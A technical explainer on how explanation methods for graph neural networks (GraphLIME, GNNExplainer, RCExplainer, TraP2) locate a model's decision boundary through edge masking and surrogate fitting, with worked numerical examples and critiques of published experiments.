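# Structure perturbation and edge masking: how explanations of graph neural networks approximate the decision boundary

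## What is the decision boundary of a graph neural network, and what does it mean to approximate it?

A graph is a set of nodes and the edges that link them. In a molecule, the atoms are nodes and the bonds are edges; in a citation network, the papers are nodes and the citations are edges. Nodes usually have features, which are lists of numbers that encode, for example, an atom's element and charge or a count of the words in a paper. A graph neural network (GNN) takes the edges and features as input and passes messages along the edges to compute a representation of a node or a whole graph. It uses that representation to assign a class to the node (such as a paper's topic) or to the graph (such as whether a molecule is toxic).

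A trained GNN outputs a class but no reasons for it. Explanation methods try to find those reasons afterwards, often by altering the graph and recording how the output changes. This can show where the network's decision boundary lies around one input, since the boundary is where the predicted class changes.

### From messages to a class

Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, break one layer of a GNN into three computations. The layer computes a message for each pair of linked nodes from their current representations and the type of link between them. Each node then aggregates the messages from its neighbours into one vector, for instance by summing or averaging. An update function combines this vector with the node's old representation to produce the new one. With $h_i^{l}$ for the representation of node $i$ after layer $l$, $r_{ij}$ for the type of link and $N_i$ for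 the neighbours of $i$:

$$m_{ij}^{l} = \text{MSG}(h_i^{l-1}, h_j^{l-1}, r_{ij}), \qquad M_i^{l} = \text{AGG}(\{m_{ij}^{l} : j \in N_i\}), \qquad h_i^{l} = \text{UPDATE}(M_i^{l}, h_i^{l-1})$$

The representations start as the raw node features. Architectures differ in how they define the three functions. For example, the graph convolutional network (GCN) averages the representations of a node's neighbours, while the graph attention network learns how much weight to give each message (Kakkad, Jannu and colleagues, 2023, *A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*).

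After one layer, a node's representation depends on its direct neighbours, and after two layers, on their neighbours as well. The part of the graph that can affect the node's representation by the final layer is its computation graph. For a given trained network, the computation graph and its features fully determine the prediction, and Ying and colleagues build their method on this fact. An explanation of one node's class can therefore ignore the rest of the graph. When the network classifies whole graphs, the computation graph is the entire input.

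The last layers turn the representation into one raw score per class, called a logit. The model predicts the class with the highest logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. With two classes, a single logit $z$ is enough. The probability of the positive class is then $1/(1+e^{-z})$, which exceeds one half exactly when $z$ is above 0.

### Where the boundary lies when edges are present or absent

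*GNNBoundary* (Wang and Shen, 2024) formally defines the decision boundary for graph classifiers. The decision region of a class is the set of all graphs that the classifier assigns to that class. The boundary between two classes is the set of graphs whose logits for those classes are equal and higher than the logits for every other class. This definition works well for a classifier of continuous measurements, where gradually increasing one measurement can make the two scores equal, but an edge is either present or absent and cannot be varied gradually.

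Take a target node with four edges, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and a network with one layer that sums its messages. The messages along the four edges are worth 2, 1, −1 and 0, and the target's own features contribute −0.5. If each letter stands for 1 when its edge is present and 0 when it is absent, the logit is

$$z = -0.5 + 2a + b - c + 0d$$

and the class is positive when $z$ is above 0. The full graph has $z = 1.5$, a probability of 0.82. Four edges allow 16 subsets. Edge *d* never alters the logit, so each row below covers two of them, one without *d* and one with it. The last column lists the edges that change the class when someone deletes them (if present) or restores them (if absent).

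| Edges kept | Logit z | Probability of positive | Class | Single edges that change the class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c / a, b, c, d | 1.5 | 0.82 | positive | a |
| a, b / a, b, d | 2.5 | 0.92 | positive | none |
| a, c / a, c, d | 0.5 | 0.62 | positive | a |
| b, c / b, c, d | −0.5 | 0.38 | negative | a, c |
| a / a, d | 1.5 | 0.82 | positive | a |
| b / b, d | 0.5 | 0.62 | positive | b, c |
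| c / c, d | −1.5 | 0.18 | negative | a |
| none / d | −0.5 | 0.38 | negative | a, b |

Ten subsets are positive and six are negative. No subset has a logit of exactly 0, so the boundary as Wang and Shen define it is empty here, even though the class changes between subsets. They have the same problem with real networks. They write that generating a graph whose two probabilities are exactly equal is practically impossible, so they accept any graph whose probabilities fall within a chosen band.

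The boundary can instead be defined as the set of pairs of graphs that differ in one edge and get different classes. Mathematicians who study functions of on/off inputs have long used this notion, and *Common Information, Noise Stability, and Their Extensions* (2022) defines it for any set of strings of zeros and ones. The 16 subsets form 32 pairs that differ in a single edge, and ten of these pairs straddle the boundary. Six of the ten differ in *a*, two in *b*, two in *c* and none in *d*. Each edge takes part in eight pairs, so the share that straddles the boundary is 0.75 for *a*, 0.25 for *b*, 0.25 for *c* and 0 for *d*. This share is called the edge's influence. The influences add up to 1.25, which is the average, over the 16 subsets, of the number of edges that can change the class on their own. O'Donnell (2021), in a textbook on such functions, relates this total to the size of the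 boundary. It equals the number of inputs times the fraction of pairs that straddle the boundary, here 4 × 10/32.

Distance between graphs also has to be measured in discrete steps. The usual measure is graph edit distance, which *GEDAN* (Leonardi, Orsi and colleagues, 2025) describes as the minimum cost of transforming one graph into another. Computing it is NP-hard, so no known algorithm stays fast as graphs grow. Most of the difficulty is in matching the nodes of one graph to the nodes of the other. An explanation method edits a graph whose nodes are already identified, so it can count the edges it has added or deleted, and its smallest possible step is one edge.

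Many methods avoid this by relaxing the problem. They let each edge have a weight anywhere between 0 and 1 and multiply its message by that weight. The 16 subsets then become the corners of a four-dimensional cube, and the boundary becomes the flat surface $2a + b - c = 0.5$ that cuts through it. With *b*, *c* and *d* fully present, the logit reaches 0 when *a* has weight 0.25. Wang and Shen point out that a loss has no gradient with respect to edges that are only present or absent. The relaxation provides one, so gradient descent can search for the boundary. However, fractional weights don't describe real graphs, since a molecule can't contain a quarter of a chemical bond. In the four-edge example, the logit inside the cube is a weighted average of the logits at the corners. This need not hold for a network with several nonlinear layers, so a crossing at fractional weights may have no counterpart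 among real graphs.

Another approach is to study the boundary in terms of the network's embedding, its internal representation of a graph as a list of continuous numbers. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Graph Neural Networks* (Bajaj, Chu and colleagues, 2021) splits a graph classifier into the layers that produce the embedding and the layers that classify it. If the network's activation functions are piecewise linear, as most common ones are, the boundary in embedding space consists of pieces of flat surfaces that divide the space into convex cells. All graphs whose embeddings fall in the same cell get the same class. This boundary is much easier to work with than a table of edge subsets, but a point just across it need not be the embedding of any graph. The boundary is also hard to draw. *GADBench* (2023), a benchmark for detecting anomalous nodes, treats plotting a GNN's boundary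 directly as infeasible. It instead reduces the network's embeddings to two dimensions and trains new classifiers on the resulting points, so the lines in its plot are the boundaries of those classifiers.

### Fitting a simple model near the input

Explanation methods describe the boundary in different ways. Some fit a surrogate model, a simple model that imitates the GNN near one input. Others look for a sufficient subgraph, a part of the graph that still gets the original class when kept alone. Still others look for a counterfactual explanation, a smallest change that changes the class. For the four-edge node, the surrogate model has coefficients 2, 1, −1 and 0, either edge *a* or edge *b* alone is a sufficient subgraph, and the counterfactual explanation is the deletion of *a*.

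The best-known surrogate method is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*. It treats the classifier as a black box. For a text, LIME makes many copies of the input with random words missing and asks the classifier for its probability on each copy. It then fits a linear model with one coefficient per word, in which copies close to the original count for more. In symbols it minimises

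$$\sum_{s} \pi(s)\,\big(f(s) - g(s)\big)^2, \qquad \pi(s) = e^{-D(s)^2/\sigma^2}$$

where $f$ is the classifier's output, $g$ the linear model, $D(s)$ the distance from copy $s$ to the original and $\sigma$ a width that sets how quickly the weights fall off. LIME also limits the number of words that may have a nonzero coefficient, so that a person can read the result. For images, patches of similar pixels take the place of words, and LIME greys them out.

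The user's choices determine how local such a model is. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (2021) calls "local" a loose term, meaning only closeness under some chosen distance. In *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability* (2018), Laugel, Renard and colleagues trained a random forest on a two-dimensional dataset of interlocking half-moons and plotted the line LIME drew for each of three points. The true boundary ran in different directions near the three points, yet LIME's lines all had similar slopes, close to the trend of the whole dataset. To fix this, they search outward from the input until the class changes, then sample around that crossing. They scored each surrogate by how well it agreed with the classifier close to the input. The average score rose from 0.67 to 0.85 on a credit dataset and from 0.85 to 0.98 on a tennis dataset. None of their data were graphs,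 but the same problem applies to any surrogate, because samples that all fall on one side of the boundary reveal little about where it runs.

Imitating the output is also different from imitating the boundary. A linear surrogate fitted to the logit of the four-edge node recovers the coefficients exactly. But changing the coefficient of *a* from 2 to 3 leaves all 16 classes the same, so the two models cannot be distinguished by their boundary alone. An exercise in O'Donnell's textbook gives a starker example. Six inputs have weights of 31, 31, 28, 21, 2 and 2, and the answer is yes when the total exceeds 58. Any two of the three heaviest inputs are enough, but any one of them with all the lighter inputs reaches at most 56. The input with weight 21 therefore never changes the answer, although a surrogate fitted to the total would give it a large coefficient.

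Random changes to words or pixels do not carry over directly to graphs. A grey patch on an image leaves the image's size and every other pixel unchanged. In text, a placeholder can replace a missing word in the same way, as Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) describe in *Which LIME should I trust?*. Graphs lack this fixed layout. Their nodes have different numbers of neighbours, and their links are discrete and carry much of the meaning, as Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*. The class may depend on the pattern that unlabelled nodes form, even if each node means nothing on its own.

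Deleting an edge also has effects that greying out a patch does not. In a two-layer network, it can cut the target off from everything behind the neighbour. If the network averages its messages, deleting an edge changes the weight of the remaining ones. The four messages in the example average 0.5, but without *d*, whose message is 0, the other three average 0.67. An edge's effect can also depend on other edges. Ying and colleagues mention tasks in which an edge matters only if another path closes a cycle with it, which no sum of separate edge scores can express.

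Researchers have nevertheless adapted the surrogate idea to graphs. GraphLIME, named after LIME, selects node features. *Perturb More, Trap More* (2020) describes a method that perturbs a graph many times, with the stated aim of fitting a local decision boundary.

### Keeping a part that is enough

A subgraph $G^F$ of a graph $G$ is sufficient if the classifier $\Phi$ gives both the same prediction, $\Phi(G^F) = \Phi(G)$. This notation comes from *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks*, in which Villia, Gouidis and Trahanias (2026) call such a subgraph a factual explanation. The full graph trivially meets the condition, so methods also require the subgraph to be small. Trying every subgraph is impractical for all but very small graphs, because 30 edges already give more than a billion subsets. GNNExplainer instead learns a fractional weight for each edge.

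In the table, edge *b* alone is sufficient for the positive class, with a logit of 0.5. Deleting *b* from the full graph also leaves a logit of 0.5, so the class stays positive. An explanation consisting of *b* is therefore correct by the definition, but it would mislead anyone who took it to mean that the prediction depends on *b*. Bajaj and colleagues make this complaint about most earlier GNN explainers and blame the high non-convexity of GNNs, roughly the many bends in the function they compute. Non-convexity cannot be the whole reason, because the logit here is linear. Redundancy is enough to produce the effect, since *a* keeps the class positive without *b*.

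A sufficient subgraph is also weaker evidence about the boundary than it may look. It identifies one graph in the positive region but doesn't show how the model classifies the graphs between that one and the original. With *b* kept, restoring *c* turns the class negative, and restoring *a* as well turns it positive again. A method that reports *b* therefore finds a graph on the positive side but doesn't show that restoring *c* alone would cross the boundary.

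### Finding the smallest change that crosses

A counterfactual explanation instead changes the predicted class. Villia and colleagues require a graph $G^{CF}$ with $\Phi(G^{CF}) \neq \Phi(G)$ that differs minimally from the original and remains plausible. For the full four-edge graph, deleting *a* gives the counterfactual by lowering the logit to −0.5. No other single deletion changes the class. When the change is the smallest possible, undoing any one of its edits restores the original class, so the counterfactual and the graph with that edit undone form one of the pairs that make up the boundary. This locates the boundary in only one place. For the graph with only *b*, the smallest changes that flip the class are deleting *b* or adding *c*, and neither involves *a*.

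A graph can gain edges as well as lose them. Villia and colleagues give the example of a classifier that uses an incomplete network of known drug interactions to predict that drugs A and B are safe together. If adding a link between A and a third drug, C, made the classifier predict a hypersensitivity reaction, a doctor whose patient already takes C would have a reason to look further. Deleting edges could not have revealed this possible reaction. *Beyond Edge Deletion* (2026) also counts edits to node features as part of the distance.

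This makes the search much larger. As a reference point, Villia and colleagues tried every combination of up to two deletions and two additions until the class changed. A graph with 25 nodes and 25 edges, about the average in one of their synthetic datasets, has roughly 12 million variants within that range. They found that the procedure required too much computation for larger graphs and often gave implausible results.

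One set of edges can sometimes serve as both kinds of explanation. RCExplainer, the method of Bajaj and colleagues, looks for edges that keep the original class on their own and whose removal moves the rest of the graph out of the decision region. Edge *a* passes both tests, with a logit of 1.5 on its own and −0.5 for the rest of the graph, while edge *b* fails the second test.

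## How does GraphLIME fit a local model, and does it perturb the structure?

GraphLIME explains the class of one node by listing the node features that matter most for it. *GraphLIME* (Huang, Yamada and colleagues, 2020) presents the method as a nonlinear version of LIME for graphs. LIME queries the classifier on altered copies of the input, but GraphLIME uses real nodes near the target as its samples and leaves the graph, including its edges, unchanged.

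### From neighbours to a list of features

The user supplies a trained GNN, the node to explain and a number of features, K. The method then takes four steps:

1. Collect the target and every node within N links of it. Huang and colleagues use N = 2 in their experiments. Yuan and colleagues suggest the number of layers in the GNN, so that the sample covers the target's computation graph.
2. Record each node's features and the probability that the GNN gives it for the class in question.
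3. Fit HSIC Lasso, a feature selection method, with the features as inputs and the probabilities as outputs.
4. Return the K features with the largest coefficients.

GraphLIME's model is local only in the sense that its samples are the nodes within N links of the target. Unlike LIME, GraphLIME does not weight its samples by closeness, so the target counts no more than any other node in its neighbourhood.

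### Matching similarities instead of predictions

*High-Dimensional Feature Selection by Feature-Wise Kernelized Lasso* (Yamada, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2012) introduced HSIC Lasso to find a few relevant features among thousands, such as genes. The ordinary lasso is a linear regression with a penalty on the size of its coefficients. The penalty sets many of them to exactly zero, leaving a short list of features, but the ordinary lasso can only detect linear relationships. To detect nonlinear ones as well, HSIC Lasso fits the similarities between samples instead of the outputs themselves.

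For $n$ nodes, GraphLIME builds an $n \times n$ matrix $L$ of how similar the GNN's predictions are for each pair of nodes. It also builds one matrix $K^{(k)}$ for each feature $k$, which records how similar the nodes are in that feature. Both use a Gaussian kernel, which equals 1 for identical values and falls towards 0 as the values move apart:

$$K^{(k)}_{ij} = e^{-(x_{ik} - x_{jk})^2 / (2\sigma_x^2)}, \qquad L_{ij} = e^{-(y_i - y_j)^2 / (2\sigma_y^2)}$$

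Here $x_{ik}$ is the value of feature $k$ at node $i$, $y_i$ is the prediction for node $i$, and the widths $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_y$ set how quickly the similarity falls.

GraphLIME next centres each matrix by multiplying it on both sides by $H = I_n - \frac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$, so that every row and column sums to zero. Without centring, the matrices would look alike just because they all share a large constant part. GraphLIME then divides each centred matrix by its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. *Ultra High-Dimensional Nonlinear Feature Selection for Big Biological Data* (Yamada, Tang and colleagues, 2016) uses this normalisation because the raw scores of different features are not comparable.

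With $\bar K^{(k)}$ and $\bar L$ for the resulting matrices, GraphLIME looks for the coefficients $\beta$ that solve

$$\min_{\beta} \; \frac{1}{2}\Big\|\bar L - \sum_{k=1}^{d}\beta_k \bar K^{(k)}\Big\|_F^2 + \rho \sum_{k=1}^{d} |\beta_k| \qquad \text{with all } \beta_k \geq 0$$

GraphLIME approximates the pattern of similarity among predictions with a weighted sum of the patterns of similarity among features. The constant $\rho$ sets the strength of the penalty. The problem is convex, so a solver can find the best solution without getting stuck in a worse one.

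Multiplying out the squared norm shows which features this favours. For a symmetric matrix, the squared Frobenius norm is the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of the matrix times itself. The first term of the objective therefore becomes

$$\frac{1}{2} - \sum_{k}\beta_k\,\text{NHSIC}(f_k, y) + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k,m}\beta_k\beta_m\,\text{NHSIC}(f_k, f_m)$$

where $\text{NHSIC}(f_k, y) = \text{tr}(\bar K^{(k)}\bar L)$ is a normalised version of the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, a measure of statistical dependence. It is near 0 when two quantities are independent and equals 1 when their normalised matrices are identical. The terms with $y$ measure relevance, and a feature that goes together with the predictions earns a large coefficient. The terms with two features measure redundancy. If two features carry much the same information, the objective has little to gain from using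 both, and one of them tends to drop out.

### A small case with numbers

For example, suppose a paper T in a citation network has links to five other papers, numbered 1 to 5, and papers 1 and 2 also link to each other. A one-layer GNN predicts whether a paper is about neuroscience by counting how many papers, among the paper itself and its direct neighbours, contain the word "neuron". From this count, $m$, it computes the logit $z = 4.4m - 6.6$, so a count of 2 gives a probability of 0.9 and a count of 1 gives 0.1.

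| Paper | "neuron" | "network" | "enzyme" | Count m | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |

GraphLIME uses only the three word columns and the probabilities. Each takes only two values here, so the NHSIC between any two of them is their squared correlation, whatever the kernel widths. The relevance is 0.5 for "neuron", 0.11 for "network" and 0.5 for "enzyme". The redundancy is 0.5 between "neuron" and "network", 0.25 between "neuron" and "enzyme", and 0 between "network" and "enzyme".

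Let $\rho$ be 0.1. "Neuron" and "enzyme" are equally relevant, so they share one coefficient $\beta$, which satisfies $\beta + 0.25\beta = 0.5 - 0.1$. This gives $\beta = 0.32$. The relevance of "network" minus its overlap with the selected words is 0.11 − 0.5 × 0.32, or about −0.05, so its coefficient stays at 0. With K = 2, GraphLIME explains T's class by the words "neuron" and "enzyme".

GraphLIME's explanation is right about "neuron" but wrong about "enzyme", a word that the GNN never uses and T does not contain. The two papers with "enzyme" happen to have a low count. Changing T's own words, as LIME would, avoids this mistake. Removing "neuron" from T lowers its count to 1 and changes its class, while adding or removing either of the other words has no effect. GraphLIME measures which features go together with the predictions across a neighbourhood, and these can differ from the features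 the GNN uses.

### Why GraphLIME is not a structure perturbation method

*GraphSVX* (Duval and Malliaros, 2021) describes several GNN explainers in a common framework, in which each method selects what to mask, generates a new graph from the mask and computes an explanation from the GNN's output. For GraphLIME, the "new" graph has the same features and edges as the original. The mask only picks out one neighbour at a time, so that the method can retrieve that neighbour's features and the GNN's existing prediction for it.

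The structure still determines which nodes are in the sample, and the GNN uses it to compute their predictions. Huang and colleagues also mention a variant that compares only linked pairs of nodes, by setting the other entries of the similarity matrices to zero. Both the standard version and this variant leave the edges unchanged and return features.

In the example, deleting the link between T and paper 1 lowers T's count to 1 and flips its class. This edge is a counterfactual explanation, but GraphLIME cannot find it. GraphLIME also returns the same explanation, "neuron" and "enzyme", for all six papers, including the three that the GNN puts in the other class, because the papers all lie within two links of one another and so have the same sample when N = 2.

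Yuan and colleagues classify GraphLIME as a surrogate method, separate from perturbation methods, and *MBEXPLAINER* (Golgoon, Franks and colleagues, 2024) classifies it the same way. GraphLIME is therefore not an example of structure perturbation. Yuan and colleagues add that it ignores nodes and edges as possible explanations and does not directly apply to graph classification. Huang and colleagues leave the explanation of structural patterns to future work. *Structural Explanations for Graph Neural Networks using HSIC* (Toyokuni and Yamada, 2023) calls this gap "a major limitation of GraphLIME" and extends the method with graph perturbation.

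### Does it approximate the decision function?

GraphLIME uses HSIC Lasso, which cannot map the GNN's curved decision boundary near a node. Huang and colleagues nevertheless motivate the method with a drawing of two classes of points separated by a curve, in which a straight line misclassifies some points and a nonlinear model follows the curve. They write that such a model can approximate the GNN's decision function "precisely".

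The main obstacle is that HSIC Lasso does not produce a classifier. Its coefficients combine similarity matrices and cannot be used to predict a new node's class from its features. In their 2012 experiments, Yamada and colleagues had to train a separate classifier to test the features they had selected. GraphLIME therefore has no boundary of its own to compare with the GNN's. It also does not report how well the similarities match. In the example, the squared mismatch is 0.62, compared with 1 if all coefficients were zero, but the user would get the same kind of list if the fit were much better or worse.

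The coefficients also don't show whether a word goes with a high or a low probability. "Neuron" goes with a high one and "enzyme" with a low one, yet both get 0.32. Yamada and colleagues restricted HSIC Lasso to non-negative coefficients in 2012 because they found negative ones hard to interpret. But allowing negative coefficients would not show the direction either, because the matrix $L$ depends only on how far apart two predictions are. A second GNN with every 0.9 and 0.1 in the table swapped would have the same $L$ and therefore the same explanation.

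For the same reason, the method does not take into account where the boundary lies. If the probabilities were 0.9 and 0.8 instead of 0.9 and 0.1, all six papers would be on the positive side, but the normalised matrix $\bar L$ and the coefficients would not change. A delta kernel would take the boundary into account, because it is positive for two samples of the same class and 0 otherwise. The 2012 version of HSIC Lasso uses this kernel for classification, where Yamada and colleagues found that it clearly outperformed the Gaussian kernel. GraphLIME uses the Gaussian kernel on probabilities, which keeps information about the model's confidence but loses the distinction between classes.

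GraphLIME also has a problem with neighbourhoods where the predictions are nearly uniform, which are likely to be common in citation networks because linked papers often share a topic. With a kernel width of 1, the centred output matrix in the example has a norm of 0.82. If the probabilities were 0.90 and 0.89, the norm would be about 0.00015. Normalisation would scale it back up to 1, so GraphLIME would return features with the same coefficients as before, even though the GNN barely distinguishes the papers. If all the predictions were identical, the centred matrix would be zero and the normalisation would divide by zero.

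The fit also leaves out part of what determines a GNN's predictions, because Huang and colleagues write the prediction for node $i$ as $f(x_i)$, as if it depended only on that node's features. Papers 2 and 5 both contain none of the three words, but their probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1 because paper 2 has a link to paper 1, so no function of a node's own features can reproduce both values. HSIC Lasso also assumes independent samples, but linked nodes have overlapping neighbourhoods and receive many of the same messages.

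Finally, GraphLIME selects a feature only if it shows some relevance on its own. For example, if a GNN assigns the positive class when exactly one of two words is present, and all four combinations are equally common, then knowing whether one word is present doesn't help predict the class. Both words have a relevance of 0, so GraphLIME selects neither, although together they determine the class.

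### The experiments on Cora and Pubmed

Huang and colleagues tested GraphLIME on two citation datasets. Cora has 2,708 papers in seven classes and 1,433 features, each recording whether a word is present. Pubmed has 19,717 papers in three classes and 500 features, each measuring how characteristic a word is of a paper. They trained two kinds of GNN, GraphSAGE and the graph attention network (GAT). They compared GraphLIME with LIME, GNNExplainer, a greedy method that removes the most influential features until the prediction changes, and a random choice of features.

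Huang and colleagues tested whether the explainers avoid useless features by adding ten random features to every node, training GNNs to more than 80% test accuracy and explaining the predictions for 200 test nodes. GraphLIME and GNNExplainer selected almost none of the random features, while LIME mostly selected between one and four. This is a modest test for GraphLIME, because random noise is unlikely to be associated with the predictions in any neighbourhood, and the test would not rule out a feature like "enzyme" in the example.

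The result for the random baseline is also odd. Its distribution resembled LIME's, but ten features drawn at random from the 1,443 on Cora would include a noisy one only about once in 14 explanations. This suggests that the random baseline selected many more than ten features or drew from a smaller pool, but Huang and colleagues do not give K for this test. When Duval and Malliaros ran a similar test with 20% extra noisy features, their own method selected almost none, and generally fewer than the other methods, including GraphLIME.

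Another experiment tested whether explanations help users decide which predictions to trust. Huang and colleagues randomly marked 30% of the features as untrustworthy. They counted a prediction as truly untrustworthy if removing those features from the input changed it. A simulated user then judged each prediction from its explanation alone. The table gives the average F1 scores for K = 10, in per cent. F1 combines the share of trusted predictions that deserved trust with the share of trustworthy predictions that the user trusted.

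| Explainer | Cora, GraphSAGE | Cora, GAT | Pubmed, GraphSAGE | Pubmed, GAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphLIME | 95.3 | 96.1 | 92.5 | 92.1 |
| LIME | 89.3 | 91.3 | 83.6 | 79.1 |
| GNNExplainer | 77.6 | 73.7 | 79.5 | 70.8 |
| Greedy | 71.7 | 72.9 | 63.5 | 55.8 |
| Random | 40.4 | 37.1 | 21.9 | 36.2 |

The gap between GraphLIME and GNNExplainer is hard to interpret because the simulated user judged them by different rules. For GraphLIME and LIME, the user removed the untrustworthy features in the explanation and distrusted the prediction only if this changed the output of a separate linear model. For GNNExplainer and the two baselines, the user distrusted the prediction if the explanation contained any untrustworthy feature. This second rule is much stricter, since ten features drawn at random would all be trustworthy only about 3% of the time. It would even penalise a perfect explainer whenever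 the GNN used an untrustworthy feature that did not decide the class.

The comparison with LIME is fairer, and GraphLIME leads by 5 to 13 points. Its use of real neighbours could explain this lead just as well as its nonlinear fit. Every feature on Cora is either 0 or 1, so a single feature has no curve for a kernel to capture.

In the remaining experiment, the simulated user had to choose the better of two GNNs. Huang and colleagues again added ten noisy features and trained pairs of GNNs whose test accuracy differed by more than five percentage points. The user chose the GNN whose explanations of 5 to 30 nodes contained fewer noisy features. GraphLIME led to the right choice more often than LIME and GNNExplainer, which did only slightly better than chance. This is better evidence that GraphLIME's explanations reflect something about the model, because both GNNs in a pair learned from the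 same kind of data and an explainer that only recognised noise could not have told them apart. Still, picking the more accurate of two models is much easier than locating a decision boundary.

### Later tests by other researchers

Olatunji and Funke (2022), in *Private Graph Extraction via Feature Explanations*, measured fidelity by keeping the features that an explanation selected, replacing the others with random noise and recording how often the predicted class stayed the same. On Cora, GraphLIME scored 0.19, compared with 0.74 for GNNExplainer and 0.89 for Zorro, a method that greedily selects features to maximise this same measure. Uniform guessing among Cora's seven classes would score about 0.14. On a Bitcoin trading network with only eight features and two classes, GraphLIME scored 0.82, but simple gradients scored 0.83.

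Olatunji and Funke conclude that GraphLIME's explanations are too short. They also report the entropy of each explanation, which measures how widely it spreads its weight. On Cora, GraphLIME's entropy was 0.88, equivalent to an even spread over two or three words. GNNExplainer's was 7.27, equivalent to an even spread over all 1,433 words. Its high fidelity means little because it kept nearly every word.

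In *Probing GNN Explainers*, Agarwal, Zitnik and Lakkaraju (2021) found a more favourable result on ogbn-arxiv, a larger citation network. They measured how much the GNN's output changed when they kept only the features or edges that an explanation ranked in the top 25%. GraphLIME had the smallest average change of nine methods, at 0.260, compared with 0.338 for the next best. This test is milder than Olatunji and Funke's because, for feature explanations, it blanks out only the target node's features, not its neighbours'. On a graph of credit card customers, GraphLIME did worse than keeping a random set of edges, with an average change of 0.038 compared with 0.020.

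Agarwal and colleagues also made small changes to a node's features and links and measured how much its explanation changed. On ogbn-arxiv, GraphLIME's instability was 0.374, almost the same as the 0.375 for randomly generated feature scores.

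## How is a local model fitted by changing edges at random?

GraphLIME leaves every edge in place, so it cannot show what the GNN would predict if an edge were missing. Structure perturbation methods test this directly. The simplest ones delete or add edges at random, run the GNN on each altered graph and fit a surrogate model to the outputs, much as LIME does after removing words from a text.

### The common recipe

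Most of these methods follow the same steps:

1. Cut the input down to the target's computation graph, since nothing outside it can affect the prediction.
2. Draw altered graphs, for example by tossing a coin for each edge and deleting the edge on tails. Each altered graph becomes a row of ones and zeros, one per edge.
3. Run the GNN on each altered graph and record its output.
4. Give more weight to the altered graphs that are closer to the original.
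5. Fit a simple model that predicts the output from the row of ones and zeros.
6. Report the edges with the largest coefficients.

If the surrogate is linear, step 5 is the same weighted fit as in LIME, with one coefficient per edge instead of one per word.

In the earlier four-edge example, fair coins make all 16 subsets equally likely. If they also have equal weight, each coefficient is the average output with the edge present minus the average output with it absent. A fit to the logit therefore returns 2, 1, −1 and 0, the exact numbers in the network.

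A fit to the class, coded as 1 for positive and 0 for negative, gives a different answer. All eight subsets with *a* are positive, but only two of the eight without it are, so the coefficient of *a* is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. The other coefficients are 0.25 for *b*, −0.25 for *c* and 0 for *d*. Apart from the minus sign, each coefficient equals the edge's influence, which is the share of pairs in which adding or deleting the edge crosses the boundary. They match because adding a given edge here never changes the class in opposite directions in different graphs. If adding an edge made some graphs positive and others negative, the two effects would cancel and the coefficient would understate the edge's influence.

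The linear fit to the class also works as a rough classifier. It predicts $0.25 + 0.75a + 0.25b - 0.25c$, and a threshold of one half classifies 14 of the 16 subsets correctly. The other two, *b* alone and *b* with *d*, fall exactly on the threshold, so even for this very simple network the linear surrogate doesn't quite reproduce the boundary. Many methods fit the probability instead, which gives coefficients of 0.41, 0.19, −0.19 and 0 for *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*.

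### TraP2: a fit to the local decision boundary?

Ji, Wang and Wu present a method called TraP2 in *Perturb More, Trap More*. They criticise earlier explainers for using only the prediction on the original input and ignoring how the GNN behaves near its local decision boundary.

TraP2 can alter the structure in three ways: by adding edges, by removing them, or by doing both at once. It also alters node features, either by setting them to zero at random or by multiplying them by random numbers. It draws 1,500 altered graphs for each explanation and assigns each one an "energy" $\gamma$, which is meant to be higher for larger changes. For the structure, the energy is

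$$\gamma_A = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\alpha_k\,\text{sim}\big(r_k', r_k\big), \qquad \text{sim}(u,v) = e^{-\cos(u,v)^2/\delta^2}$$

Here $r_k$ records which nodes the target can reach in $k$ steps in the original graph, and $r_k'$ does the same for the altered graph. The constants $\alpha_k$ give more weight to changes close to the target. Ji and colleagues use three steps, with constants of 0.48, 0.29 and 0.23. A similar term measures the change in the features, and the total energy is the sum of the two.

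The surrogate $g$ then minimises

$$\sum_{j=1}^{1500}\sum_{c}\frac{1}{\gamma_j}\,\mathcal{L}\big(f_c(j),\, g_c(j)\big) + \lambda\,\Omega(w)$$

where $f_c(j)$ and $g_c(j)$ are the GNN's and the surrogate's outputs for class $c$ on altered graph $j$, $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far apart they are, and $\Omega$ is a lasso penalty that keeps most coefficients small.

TraP2 changes edges, but its surrogate has a coefficient for each feature of each node and none for edges. A changed edge affects the surrogate only through the nodes that the target can still reach. If the input records only whether each node is within reach, some structural changes don't alter it. For example, deleting one of the two edges furthest from the target in a six-node cycle breaks the cycle but leaves every node within three steps. After fitting the surrogate, TraP2 adds up the absolute coefficients of each node, picks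 the highest-scoring nodes and returns the original edges between them. Because the coefficients are made absolute, the scores don't distinguish nodes that support the class from nodes that oppose it.

**The weights and samples are not local.** The cosine of two reachability rows lies between 0 and 1, and the stated width $\delta$ is 25, so the similarity lies between $e^{-1/625}$, about 0.998, and 1. The same range applies to each node's features when TraP2 masks them. The largest weight is therefore at most 0.2% greater than the smallest, which makes the weights nearly equal. The formula also ranks the samples in the intended order only if "cosine" means a similarity, but Ji and colleagues call it a distance. On a scale from 0 to 100, a width of 25 would separate near and far samples sharply, so their code may differ from the printed formula.

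The samples don't make the fit local either, because TraP2 changes each edge with a probability of 0.5. In a computation graph with 30 edges, random removal at this rate deletes 15 on average, and only about one altered graph in 240,000 loses three or fewer. The mixed pattern flips each pair of nodes between linked and unlinked with the same probability, so every pair is equally likely to end up linked or unlinked, and the altered graph retains nothing of the original structure. A tree with 30 nodes and 29 edges would typically become a graph with about 218 edges. Ji and colleagues don't state which pattern they used in their experiments.

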